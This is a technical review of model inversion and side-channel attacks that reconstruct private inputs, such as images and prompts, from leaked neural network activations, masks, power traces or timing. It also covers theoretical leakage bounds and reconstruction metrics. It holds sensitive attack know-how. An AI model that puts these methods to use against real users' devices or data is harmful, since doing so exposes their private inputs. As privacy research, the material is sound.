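# Reconstructing Private Inputs from Leaked Neural Network Activations

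## What leaks from a running network and how a reconstruction is judged

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as a photograph, a medical scan or a typed prompt, into an output, such as a label or the next word of a reply. The chain produces many intermediate numbers that depend on the input. An outsider who obtains these numbers, or a physical trace that the machine gives off while computing them, can try to work backwards to the input. Security researchers call such an unintended signal a side channel. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2024), a review of physical attacks on neural networks, that encrypting the pictures sent to a device does not close this channel, because the device has to decrypt them before it can process them.

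### One image through the first layers

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) uses the image classifier VGG-16 as an example victim. VGG-16 takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue brightness values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all.

The first operation is a convolution. A small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides across the picture, and at each position the hardware multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products. Suppose the picture is greyscale and the kernel is three by three, with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over a patch with brightness 10 in the left column and 200 in the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. The sum is −570 if the two brightnesses are swapped, and 0 if the patch is uniform. This kernel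 therefore detects where the picture brightens from left to right.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the three patches now give 570, 0 and 0. These outputs are called activations. A feature map is the grid of activations that one kernel produces over the whole picture. Its layout matches the picture's, so an edge in the top left corner of the picture shows up in the top left of the map. VGG-16 has 64 kernels in its first layer, which produce 64 maps with about 3.2 million activations in total, about 21 times as many numbers as the picture contains. Together, these activations are the layer's features for that picture. The mask has a 1 wherever an activation is nonzero and a 0 elsewhere. Here it is 1, 0, 0, which records where the edge is but not how strong it is.

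Max pooling then divides each map into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the largest activation in each, discarding the other three values and the largest one's exact position. VGG-16 pools five times and ends up with 512 maps of seven by seven, or 25,088 numbers, a sixth as many as in its input.

So deeper layers keep less detail, partly because the ReLU gives different inputs the same output, as it did with the uniform patch and the darkening one, and partly because training tunes the weights for a task such as naming the object, which seldom requires the pattern on a shirt. In their survey *Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) agree that deeper layers hold less low-level detail but warn that depth alone guarantees little privacy, because the protection varies with the architecture and the task.

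The principle is much the same for language models, though their parts differ. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass a list of numbers for each token, its hidden state, from layer to layer. Each layer contains a block of units that may also end in a ReLU, which sets many values to zero, so text can leave masks too. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, profiled models with ReLU or its square and found that a neuron was active for only about 1.5% to 26% of tokens on average, depending on the model.

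### From a signal to an estimate of the input

Recovering an input takes two steps. An attacker first has to obtain a signal, which is a problem of hardware, operating systems or network protocols, and then estimate the input from it, which is a problem of statistics.

The attack by Jo and colleagues illustrates both measurement and reconstruction. It targets software that runs a language model faster by skipping the weights of inactive neurons. The attacker controls the host computer, which cannot read the victim's protected memory but can observe which pages of it the victim accesses. These observations reveal which of 100 monitored neurons were active for each token. The attacker then searches for the tokens that would have produced the same record of activity.

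*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) lists leaks through caches, memory traffic, running time, power draw, electromagnetic emissions and the moments when a graphics processor switches from one user's work to another's. Measuring some of these requires a probe next to the chip, but software on a shared machine can measure others remotely.

In split inference, a device runs the first few layers of a network and sends the resulting features to a server that runs the rest. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, explain that this is usually done because a phone or sensor lacks the computing power, storage or battery for the whole network. If the server is the attacker, it needs hardly any measurement, because the device already sends it the features as part of normal operation.

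Papers differ in which of the two steps they test, measurement or reconstruction. Studies of split inference give the attacker an exact message and test how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Etim and colleagues measured real voltage changes on a chip, but their victim circuit implemented a single filter of a first layer, and they amplified its signal and slowed its clock. Combining the best measurement from one paper with the best reconstruction from another does not amount to a demonstrated attack.

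The reconstruction step has a compact statement:

o = O(f(x)) + noise

The private input is x, and f is the layers up to the point of the leak, so f(x) is the features. O describes how the leak transforms the features, and o is what the attacker observes. The attacker tries to recover x, or something close to it, from o. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, use this equation without the noise term, which suits a server that receives its message intact, but a power measurement needs it.

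Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. It is usually ill-posed, meaning that many different inputs fit the same observation. The example kernel gives zero for every uniform patch and every darkening patch.

### The forms an observation takes

The best case for the attacker is that O changes nothing, so o is the exact features. This happens in plain split inference, because the server needs the features to finish the computation.

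The activations an attacker obtains may contain errors. A device may round its activations before sending them, or add noise as a defence. In attacks on hardware, the attacker must estimate each value from a noisy measurement, which introduces errors. Attackers of cryptographic chips often average out such noise over many runs with the same key, but Horváth and colleagues note that a network typically processes each input only once. A security camera, for example, will never capture quite the same frame again, so the attacker has only a single trace.

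In split inference, a mask without values arises when a device saves bandwidth by keeping only its largest activations, because the device must then indicate which ones it kept. In one set-up that Hoefler and colleagues tested, a layer has 8,192 activations and the device keeps 409. By their formula, the positions take at most about 2,350 bits, compared with 131,072 bits for all the activations at 16-bit precision. Hardware and serving software expose masks when they skip work on zeros and an outsider can observe the skipping, as in the attack on protected memory above. *SparLeak* (2026) studies a related leak on shared graphics processors. Some language models reduce computation by attending to only part of the preceding text, and the record of which tokens they selected is also a string of yes-or-no values.

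The least informative observation is an aggregate trace, in which each reading mixes the effects of many units. Power consumption is the standard example. Etim and colleagues placed a small sensor circuit on the same reprogrammable chip as the victim and tracked dips in the voltage of their shared power supply. The attacker can separate the colours if the victim processes red, green and blue in turn. If the victim processes them in parallel, each reading blends all three, and the attacker can recover at most a grey picture.

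A power reading most closely follows the Hamming weight of the data, the number of 1s in its binary form, because more 1s generally mean more switching in the circuit and more current. The brightness levels 127 and 128 look identical to a person, yet their Hamming weights are seven and one. Conversely, 70 of the 256 possible levels have a Hamming weight of four, so even a perfect reading of the weight can leave the pixel's brightness uncertain.

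Running time can be coarser still. Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBleed*, found that Intel and Nvidia processors finish sooner when more activations are zero, so the total time reflects roughly how many zeros there were but not where they were. They used this to infer which of ten surgical procedures a hidden hospital record contained, with 70% accuracy on an Nvidia A100, compared with 10% for guessing. They did not recover an image. Timing reveals more when the attacker can time each multiplication separately. *Leaky Nets* (2021) used such timings to separate zero from nonzero pixels, which reproduced handwritten digits on a black background reasonably well, but the method does not work for general images.

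### What the attacker knows beforehand

An observation is more useful to an attacker who knows the network. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and the weights and can compute f for any candidate image. The attacker can also compute gradients, which show how to change the candidate to bring its features closer to the observed ones. Such access is plausible because, as He et al. observe, many owners simply download a published model and deploy it.

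With query-only access, the attacker can feed in chosen inputs and see the resulting features, but not the weights. The attacker can then train an inverse network on these pairs. This is usually called black-box access, but in the survey by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a black-box attacker sees only the model's final probabilities or labels, which is a much weaker position. In another setting considered by He and colleagues, the attacker cannot query at all and must first build an imitation of the missing layers.

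An attacker can have auxiliary data with or without the weights. For example, a server that handles face pictures for one customer may well have face pictures from other sources.

Hardware attacks require more assumptions about what the attacker has and knows. Horváth and colleagues assume the attacker can rehearse on a second device identical to the victim's, and they sort attacks by whether the attacker also knows the input's dimensions, the architecture and the weights. This knowledge affects how much the attacker can recover. Methods that recover exact pixel values need both the architecture and the weights. Attackers without the weights have obtained silhouettes. The review's own experiment used neither and identified which digit a chip was processing from its electromagnetic emissions with 88.6% accuracy, but reconstruction of the image was not attempted. Etim and colleagues add that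 their attack benefits from knowing how the circuit schedules the arithmetic, since two chips running the same network can give quite different traces.

Even a well-informed attacker has to choose among the many inputs that fit the observation, and that choice calls for a prior. The standard recipe, which He and colleagues and Hoefler and colleagues both use, is to look for the candidate x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

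mismatch between O(f(x′)) and o, plus λ × Ω(x′)

The mismatch term penalises disagreement with the leak. Ω is the prior, a penalty on implausible images, weighted by λ. A simple choice for Ω is total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth areas with few boundaries. For features from deeper layers, He and colleagues advise a larger λ, because those features constrain the input less and the reconstruction must rely more on the prior. A trained image generator is a much stronger prior, since it confines the search to images that look real. For text, Jo and colleagues used the language model itself as the prior. They tried candidate words in order of likelihood given the words already recovered, and kept the first one whose mask matched. An inverse network learns a prior from its training pairs instead of using an explicit Ω. If it was trained to minimise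 squared error, it tends to average over the images it cannot distinguish, which blurs the result.

A prior does not add to the information that leaked. A face generator will return a sharp, believable face even when the observation barely constrains what the face looks like. Etim and colleagues use a trained model to recolour a grey reconstruction, and they carefully distinguish the colours the model predicted from what the side channel supplied.

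### Neighbouring problems

"Model inversion" has two meanings. Fang et al. define it as an attack that starts from a trained model and tries to recover its training data. He et al. also use the term in their title, but their attack recovers an input that a user submits to the model after training.

A model's weights reflect its whole training set, and Zhou and colleagues note that attacks on them usually yield representative examples or attributes, or a subset of the data. The weights contain no trace of a picture that someone submits later, which He and colleagues give as a reason why inputs are harder to recover than training data. That is fair for an attacker who has only the weights, but one who also has features computed from the picture has far more specific information about it.

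In gradient inversion, several parties train a model together and share gradients, which are the corrections to the weights computed from each party's data. The attacker reconstructs training examples from these gradients. Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training set, and model stealing, which copies the model, do not aim at reconstruction.

### Scores and their blind spots

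Researchers can compare a reconstruction with the original input, which a real attacker cannot do, and most report one or more of a small set of scores.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and puts it on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and the unit is the decibel. At 20 decibels the typical error is a tenth of the brightness range, and at 40 it is a hundredth. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) reports 19.4, 17.0 and 15.8 decibels for an existing method, GLASS, at three successive split points. In another of its test settings, GLASS scored 15.2, 14.0 and 14.5, so the deepest split was not the safest. PSNR treats every pixel alike and ignores how pixels form shapes. A picture shifted sideways by one pixel can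 score badly even though a viewer would notice nothing. A large plain background can give a failed reconstruction a good score if the background matches, so *LightSplit* (2026) adds scores for the foreground alone on images dominated by black.

SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and identical images score 1. It matches human perception better than PSNR does, but it doesn't account for what the picture shows. Even a worthless reconstruction scores above zero. When Hoefler and colleagues ran a control with a random mask that carried no information about the image, their inverse network still reached an SSIM of 0.14 on small natural images, 0.21 on larger ones and 0.28 on faces, presumably because faces resemble one another. An SSIM of 0.3 on faces is therefore little better than the control, and the score is hard to interpret without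 such a baseline.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained convolutional network and measures the distance between their feature maps, so a lower score means the images are more similar. It depends less on exact alignment than the pixel scores do. But it can detect only differences that the network is sensitive to, and it was not designed to tell whether two similar faces belong to the same person.

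Semantic similarity is meant to measure directly whether people can recognise the original in a reconstruction. Older scores followed human judgement only weakly, so Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, had five annotators judge each reconstruction and used the verdicts to train a network called SemSim. It places an original near its recognisable reconstructions and far from the unrecognisable ones. The score is the distance between the original and a reconstruction, so lower means closer. For ordinary object photographs, however, "recognisable" meant that annotators could name the right class, so a reconstruction showing a generic dog instead of somebody's own dog could count as a leak. The reconstructions were also made from gradients, and an inverse network working from activations may make different kinds of mistakes.

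For faces, a sharper test is whether the reconstruction identifies the right person. Hoefler and colleagues run it through a face-recognition network and search for a match in a gallery with one picture of each of 211 people. The gallery never includes the picture being reconstructed. The rank-1 re-identification rate is how often the right person is the top match, and the rank-5 rate is how often that person is among the top five. Random guessing would give a rank-1 rate of 1 in 211, or 0.47%. These rates measure only whether identity is recovered, not the background or what the person is doing. They also depend on the size of the gallery, since the right face is easier to find among 211 than among a million.

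For text, token accuracy is the share of tokens that the attacker recovers correctly and in the right position. BLEU, which Jo and colleagues report, measures how many short word sequences the reconstruction and the original share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither metric gives credit for synonyms, and both weight all tokens about equally. A reconstruction could therefore miss a patient's name with 95% of the prompt's tokens correct, or recover little besides the name with 20% correct.

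## Theory: how far activations determine the input

### A mask as a set of half-spaces

A picture with two pixels, whose brightnesses x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, is a point in a square with sides of length 1. A unit in a network's first layer multiplies the pixels by its weights, adds a constant called the bias and passes the sum through the ReLU. The sum is positive on one side of a straight line, where the unit is on, and negative on the other, where it is off. An attacker who knows the weights and learns whether the unit is on or off learns which side of the line the picture is on. With three pixels the line becomes a plane, and with the 150,528 numbers of a VGG-16 input it becomes a hyperplane, a flat boundary in more dimensions. Each side is a half-space, and a first-layer mask confines the input to the region where the half-spaces of all the units overlap.

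Suppose the layer has three units, which compute these sums before the ReLU:

A = x1 − x2

B = x1 + x2 − 1

C = x1 − 0.5

The leaked mask is (on, off, on). Because A is on, x1 exceeds x2, which rules out half of the square. Because B is off, the brightnesses add up to at most 1, which leaves a quarter of the square. C is on, so x1 is above 0.5, which leaves a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) and an area of 1/8.

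Each bit halved the area only because of the order in which the attacker learned them. If B is off and C is on, A must be on, so an attacker who learned A last would have gained nothing from it. The three lines cross at the centre of the square and cut it into six pieces, so only six of the eight on/off combinations can occur. For a picture drawn uniformly at random, the mask carries an average of 2.5 bits instead of 3.

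Activation values narrow down the input much faster. If the attacker also learns that A equals 0.4, then x1 − x2 = 0.4, and the triangle shrinks to the line segment from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3). If C equals 0.1, then x1 is 0.6 and x2 must be 0.2, so the attacker has recovered the picture. B doesn't help at this step because the ReLU replaced its value of −0.2 with zero.

An active unit whose value leaks gives an equation, while an inactive one gives only an inequality. Fixing n pixel values takes n independent equations. VGG-16's first layer has about 21 activations for every number in the picture, so one active unit in 21 would be enough if their equations were independent. However, having more active units doesn't guarantee more independent equations. For example, the edge-detecting kernel described earlier has weights that sum to zero, so away from the borders, brightening the whole picture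 by the same amount leaves its output unchanged. If a layer had only such kernels, those activations would not reveal the overall brightness, however many leaked.

A device that keeps only its largest activations produces a slightly different mask, from which an attacker can infer that every kept unit was at least as large as every dropped one. In the first layer, each of these comparisons also confines the picture to a half-space. For the picture (0.6, 0.2), a device that kept one of the three units would keep A. An attacker who knew only that A was kept could infer that x1 exceeds x2 and that x2 is at most 0.5, which leaves 3/8 of the square.

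In deeper layers the boundaries bend, because each unit works on numbers that have already passed through a ReLU. For example, a second-layer unit D might add ReLU(x1 − x2) to ReLU(x2 − x1) and subtract 0.3, so that it is on whenever the two brightnesses differ by more than 0.3. The pictures that turn D on form two separate triangles in opposite corners of the square. An attacker who knows only that D is on can tell that there is an edge but not which side of it is brighter.

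### Counting bits

The area of a region is hard to compute for a real network, but the number of possible masks is easy. If a device retains k of d units, there are C(d, k) ways to choose them, so the mask carries at most log₂ C(d, k) bits. A good approximation is d × H₂(k/d), where H₂ is the binary entropy:

H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If each retained value takes b bits, the values add k × b bits. Hoefler and colleagues divide the total by d to get a rate per unit, with ρ for the retained fraction k/d:

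rate = H₂(ρ) + ρb

In the earlier example, where a device keeps 5% of 8,192 units, H₂ is about 0.286, which gives the 2,350 bits for the positions. The input is a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture, which takes 64 × 64 × 3 × 8 = 98,304 bits in raw form, about 42 times as much. Sending the values at 16-bit precision would add roughly 6,500 bits. If the device keeps only 2% of the units, the bits needed for the values fall in proportion, from 0.8 to 0.32 per unit of the layer, but the bits needed for the positions fall less, from 0.286 to 0.141. Each retained position then takes about 7 bits instead of 5.7, because it singles out one unit among more dropped ones.

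These figures are upper limits on leakage as well as on message size. The mask is a function of the input, so it cannot carry more information about the input than it has bits, and later processing cannot add any. The actual leakage is usually lower because some units tend to switch on together, which makes some masks far more common than others. The same kind of count applies to expert selections in language models.

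On average, around 2^96,000 different pixel grids share each mask, but nearly all of them are coloured static, which an attacker can dismiss at once. Privacy depends on how many plausible pictures share the mask, and that number can't be determined from the bit count.

The number of bits leaked also doesn't determine which details of the input they reveal. In the two-pixel square, a vertical strip where x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.625 and x2 can be anything has area 1/8, the same as the triangle, so either observation gives three bits. The strip narrows x1 to within a narrow range and reveals nothing about x2, while the triangle reveals a little about both. Singling out one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits. A 2,350-bit mask could therefore identify the person in a photo, but all of its bits could instead describe the wallpaper behind them. Which of these happens depends only on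 the network's weights, so researchers have to measure the leakage of masks by experiment.

A few bits can also be enough to approximate an input. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, averaged all the training images of each digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An attacker who learned only the label (log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits) could present the average image for that label, and for digits such as 0, 1 and 7 it looked surprisingly close to the original. Any features good enough to classify the digit must contain those 3.3 bits, so on MNIST no defence can prevent this much reconstruction without giving up accuracy. This fails on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, because the average of many cat images does not look like any particular cat.

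### Recovery from signs alone

Signal processing has a precedent for recovering a signal from yes-or-no data. In compressed sensing, an instrument records fewer weighted sums than the signal has entries. The signal can still be recovered because it is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Boufounos and Baraniuk (2008), in *1 bit compressive sensing*, kept only the sign of each sum. They used the signs as constraints and looked for a sparse signal of length 1 that satisfied them, which worked significantly better than treating the signs as measured values of +1 and −1. Doubling the signal changes no signs, so the method can recover the signal's direction but not its scale.

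Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *One-Bit Compressed Sensing by Linear Programming*, proved when a signal can be recovered, up to scale, from only the signs of weighted sums of its entries. Suppose the signal has n entries, at most s of them nonzero, and the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution. An efficient algorithm can then recover it from a number of signs proportional to s × log²(n/s). With high probability, a single set of random weights works for all such signals. Halving the error takes 32 times as many signs under their theorem, though they expected that this could be improved.

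The proof uses the fact that each sign puts the signal on one side of a random hyperplane through the origin. These hyperplanes cut the set of sparse, unit-length signals into cells, and with enough hyperplanes, any two signals in the same cell are nearly the same.

Trained neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, even though a ReLU mask is also a list of signs. Trained weights are far from independent random draws. A convolution reuses the same few weights at every position and computes each output from only a small patch. Photographs are not mostly zeros, although they can be close to sparse after a suitable change of coordinates. From the second layer on, the boundaries in input space where a sign changes are bent rather than flat.

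The signs of random weighted sums identify a signal only under certain conditions, as Plan and Vershynin show with a counterexample. If every weight is +1 or −1 at random, the signals (1, 0, 0, …) and (1, ½, 0, …) give identical signs however many sums are taken, because the second entry changes each sum by at most a half and never outweighs the first. A trained network could similarly fail to distinguish some inputs.

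Still, the mismatch does not show that masks are safe. Biases shift a network's hyperplanes away from the origin, so a mask can reveal something about scale, which pure signs cannot. An attacker with a good prior also only has to distinguish between realistic images, whereas the theorem covers every sparse signal. Hoefler and colleagues seem right to cite one-bit compressed sensing as a precedent and then measure the leakage of trained networks directly.

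### Lower bounds on the attacker's error

A defender would like a guarantee that no attacker can get the average reconstruction error below some level. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) derives one for a device that adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to its features before sending them.

Fisher information compares how strongly the features respond to a change in the input with how much noise hides that response. The Jacobian J records how much each feature changes when each pixel changes slightly. The Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, and Maeng and colleagues call the average of its diagonal entries dFIL. A high dFIL means that small changes to pixels stand out clearly from the noise.

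For an unbiased attack, meaning one whose reconstructions are right on average for every input, a classical result called the Cramér-Rao bound says that the mean squared error is at least 1/dFIL. Real attacks are hardly ever unbiased, because they use a prior. An attacker who ignores the leak and always answers with the average picture is badly biased, yet may beat 1/dFIL easily if the noise is strong. Maeng and colleagues therefore turned to another classical result, the van Trees inequality, which covers every attack:

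mean squared error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + prior term)

The prior term is large when the likely inputs cluster tightly. If the pixels follow independent normal distributions with standard deviation τ, the term equals 1/τ².

A strong prior can greatly lower the guaranteed error. If dFIL is 100, an unbiased attacker has an error of at least 0.01. With τ at 0.5, the prior term is only 4 and the guarantee falls slightly, to 1/104. With τ at 0.05, the value in one of Maeng and colleagues' tests, the prior term is 400 and the guarantee falls to 1/500, or 0.002, although the network and the noise are the same. But in this second case, an attacker with no leak could achieve 0.0025 by guessing the average, so the leak contributes very little. A low guaranteed error can therefore result from a leaky network or from predictable inputs, and computing the bound without the leak as well helps tell which.

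The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The features must contain random noise. As σ shrinks to zero, dFIL grows without limit and the bound falls to zero, even for a network that discards most of the picture.
- The network must be smooth. Maeng and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a smooth relative and max pooling with averaging.
- The distribution of inputs must be smooth too, which that of natural images isn't. They added noise to the pictures themselves and estimated the prior term from data. With generous noise (a standard deviation of 0.25) the bound held on CIFAR-10, but with very little (0.01) an attack beat it, probably because the estimate had understated how much the prior reveals.
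- The bound is an average over inputs, so individual pictures can fare worse, and it concerns squared error only.

This theory does not apply to bare masks, because a mask stays constant as a pixel changes, then jumps when a unit switches. Its Jacobian is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Using that zero in the formula would wrongly imply that masks leak nothing.

Hwang and colleagues improved the bound by treating each direction of change separately, whereas the 2023 bound depends only on the total Fisher information. For example, if a picture has two independent features, say overall brightness and contrast, with information of 199 and 1, then ignoring the prior, the 2023 bound is 2/(199 + 1), or 0.01. The newer bound averages the separate errors, ½ × (1/199 + 1/1), or about 0.5. The 2023 bound does not reflect that the device almost completely hides the contrast.

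They also derived a version of the bound that works without noise. It considers only the directions that the network discards for every input, and measures how well the prior alone could fill them in. If there are no such directions, the bound is zero, so it is useful for a layer that compresses the picture into fewer numbers but much less useful for an early layer with more outputs than inputs. In practice, the researchers also had to choose a cut-off below which a faint direction counts as discarded. With a cut-off of one ten-thousandth of the strongest direction, the bounds held in all their tests, but at one hundredth, some attacks beat them. The practical guarantee is therefore weaker than the theorem, because it depends on choosing the cut-off well.

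For trained networks split at deeper layers, the attacks did much worse than the bounds allowed. Hwang and colleagues could not tell whether the theory leaves out some of the protection that depth provides or the attacks were too weak. They also proved a similar bound for LPIPS. The attacks never violated it, but it stayed almost flat when the network compressed its input, which is where a defender would want it to distinguish good designs from bad.

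Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, took a different route. Their starting point is the conditional entropy H(x|z), which measures how uncertain the input x remains once the attacker has the features z. For an input with d numbers, and with entropy in natural units, no attack can do better than

mean squared error ≥ (1/2πe) × exp(2H(x|z)/d)

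The proof relies on the normal distribution having the highest entropy of all distributions with a given spread. High remaining entropy therefore requires a large spread, which means a large error.

In the two-pixel example, suppose all pictures in the square are equally likely and the attacker has the mask (on, off, on). The remaining entropy is the logarithm of the area, ln(1/8), which gives a bound of about 0.007 per pixel, compared with a true minimum of 0.014. If the attacker also learns that A equals 0.4, only the line segment remains. A segment has no area, so the entropy drops to minus infinity and the bound to zero. The true minimum is still about 0.003, because the attacker does not know where on the segment the picture lies. Exact values can therefore remove this guarantee even when the attacker is still uncertain about the picture, which is why Xia and colleagues also add noise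 to the features.

Applying the formula to a network takes two more steps, both of which make the result less certain. The first is to assume that the features follow a mixture of normal distributions, which makes the information in them easy to bound. The second is to substitute a constant for the entropy of the images before any leak, because nobody can calculate that entropy. The resulting numbers can be used to rank versions of a network but don't guarantee a particular error. The ranking looks useful, since in a test on CIFAR-10 with varying noise, the error of a trained attack rose steadily, roughly exponentially, with the estimated entropy.

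Both families of bounds assume that the attacker knows the true distribution of inputs, so better image generators do not invalidate a correctly computed bound. But a bound may not hold if it was computed for the wrong distribution. For example, a guarantee computed for photographs in general does not cover an attacker who knows that the camera always watches the same hallway, because that attacker has far fewer possible images to consider.

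### Why the most accurate guess is often a blur

The bounds describe the smallest possible error, and it is also possible to say exactly which guess achieves it. Fix an observation o, and let μ be the average of all inputs that fit it, each weighted by its probability given o. For any guess g, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E‖x − g‖² = E‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ − g‖²

The third part, a product of x − μ and μ − g, vanishes because x − μ averages to zero. Of the other two, the attacker can't change the spread of the inputs around μ, and the remaining part is zero only if g equals μ. The best guess is therefore the average, μ, which statisticians call the conditional mean.

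An inverse network trained on squared error blurs its output wherever the images that share the same features differ (Perera, Merlos et al., 2026, *Conditioning Source and Velocity*). If half of those images have an edge slightly to the left and half have it slightly to the right, the network outputs a soft ramp between the two positions.

The average of the inputs that fit an observation may not even fit it itself. Unit D, for example, is on when two pixels differ by more than 0.3. If all pictures are equally likely, those with a brighter left pixel are balanced by their mirror images, and the average over both triangles is (0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey. This is the most accurate guess by squared error, but it would have left D switched off, and it shows no edge even though the leak revealed that there is one.

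Choosing the single most probable input instead of the average does not solve the problem. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) tried this on noisy handwritten digits mixed with some blank images. The noisier the images became, the more often the most probable answer was a blank. Hwang and colleagues note that minimizing the mismatch plus λ times a prior penalty gives exactly the most probable input if the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the penalty is the negative logarithm of an image's probability, and λ = 2σ².

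Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict between accuracy and realism is general. They distinguish distortion, which is how far a reconstruction is from the original, from perceptual quality, which is how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble real images. Whenever the observation does not determine the input, the best attainable perceptual quality stays the same or gets worse as the permitted distortion falls. This holds for any distortion measure, including SSIM and scores based on neural network features, though the conflict tends to be milder for scores that capture the content of an image. It is sharpest at the extremes where, for example, a method that is already very accurate has to give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate.

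They also showed that requiring realistic reconstructions at most doubles the minimum expected squared error, a loss of 3 decibels in PSNR. Instead of using the average, the attacker draws one image at random from those that fit the observation, in proportion to their probability. Such draws are statistically indistinguishable from real images. The original and the draw differ from the average independently and by the same expected squared amount, so the expected squared error between them is exactly double the minimum. With unit D, the grey guess has an error of about 0.098 per pixel (10.1 decibels), while a random draw has an error of 0.197 (7.1 decibels). The draw always shows a crisp edge, but the bright side is wrong half the time.

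Some methods can do better than a random draw at the same level of realism. Freirich and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, set out to find the exact shape of the trade-off, which Blau and Michaeli had left open. For squared error and a standard distance between distributions, the Wasserstein-2 distance, *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives their result as

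smallest error = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the error of the conditional mean, P* is the distance between the distribution of these means and that of real images, and P is the distance that the attacker will tolerate, up to P*. The extra error grows with the square of P* − P, so halving the distance from real images adds only a quarter of the error that eliminating it would.

In a comparison of 16 methods for enlarging small photographs, Blau and Michaeli found that the most realistic results had errors nearly √2 times as large as the most accurate ones. They measured root-mean-square error, so this is close to the predicted doubling of mean squared error. Anyone inverting features faces the same choice between accuracy and realism. A blurry reconstruction with a good PSNR may come from the same leak as a sharp one with a worse PSNR. Perera and colleagues point out that the amount of guesswork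 in the sharp one varies between images and between parts of the same image.

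## Experiments with exact features: searching for a matching image

An attacker with white-box access and exact features can apply the standard recipe directly: guess a picture, compare its features with the leaked ones, adjust the guess and try again. The total to minimise is then

d(f(x), h) + λ × Ω(x)

Here h is the leaked features, and d is their distance from the features of the guess, usually the sum of squared differences. Since 2014, researchers have mostly worked on the prior, Ω, and changed little else in the formula.

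### One step of the search

The two-pixel example is small enough that we can follow a search by hand. The network's three units compute x1 − x2 (A), x1 + x2 − 1 (B) and x1 − 0.5 (C), each followed by a ReLU. For the private picture (0.6, 0.2), they output 0.4, 0 and 0.1, and the attacker has these three numbers.

Suppose the attacker's first guess is (0.8, 0.4), which gives A = 0.4, B = 0.2 and C = 0.3. A already matches, while B and C are each 0.2 too high, so the squared distance is 0.08. Raising x1 raises both B and C, while raising x2 raises only B, so the gradient is 0.8 for x1 and 0.4 for x2. The attacker subtracts a quarter of the gradient from the guess, which moves it to (0.6, 0.3) and reduces the squared distance to 0.01. A second step leads to (0.65, 0.25) and a squared distance of 0.0025, and further steps approach (0.6, 0.2).

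A search on a real network works the same way, but with many more numbers. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. Here, the search changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

The result of the search can depend on where it starts. At (0.2, 0.5), all three units are off and stay off if either pixel changes slightly, so the gradient is zero and a search that starts there never moves. A large network nearly always has some active units, but its search can still end in a local optimum, where every small change makes the match worse even though a far better image exists.

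The prior can also introduce error. For two pixels, total variation is the difference between them. Adding it with λ = 0.1 moves the best answer from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.25), which weakens the edge. The leaked values already determined this picture, so the prior could only make the answer worse.

### Smoothness as the only prior

Researchers were inverting small networks by gradient descent in the 1980s. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, added priors for natural images and applied the method to AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They wanted to know what each layer retains of a picture, not to plan an attack. They started from random noise and used two penalties, one on extreme pixel values and one on total variation. The usual form of total variation left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. A version that penalizes large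 jumps between neighboring pixels more heavily removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

Inverting each of AlexNet's 20 layers (counting steps such as the ReLU and pooling separately) for 100 photographs produced faithful pictures from the convolutional layers, though they became fuzzier in deeper layers. The last layer outputs only 1,000 numbers, and inverting it produced rough sketches with recognisable parts in the wrong places, such as several copies of a flamingo at different positions and sizes.

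At the last layer, the search could match the features closely and still return an image that looked nothing like the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the typical distance between the features of two different photographs. It was 8.5% with a strong smoothness penalty and 5.3% with a penalty a hundred times weaker, but the weaker penalty produced an image that barely resembled a natural one. An attacker therefore cannot conclude from a small mismatch that the reconstruction is right.

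In 2019, He and colleagues turned this diagnostic tool into an attack on split inference. They called it regularized maximum likelihood estimation, or rMLE. It starts from a uniform grey image and uses total variation as its only prior. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional layers, reconstructions from the activations after the first layer had an SSIM of 0.996. This fell to 0.694 after the fourth layer and 0.163 after the sixth. He and colleagues treated anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

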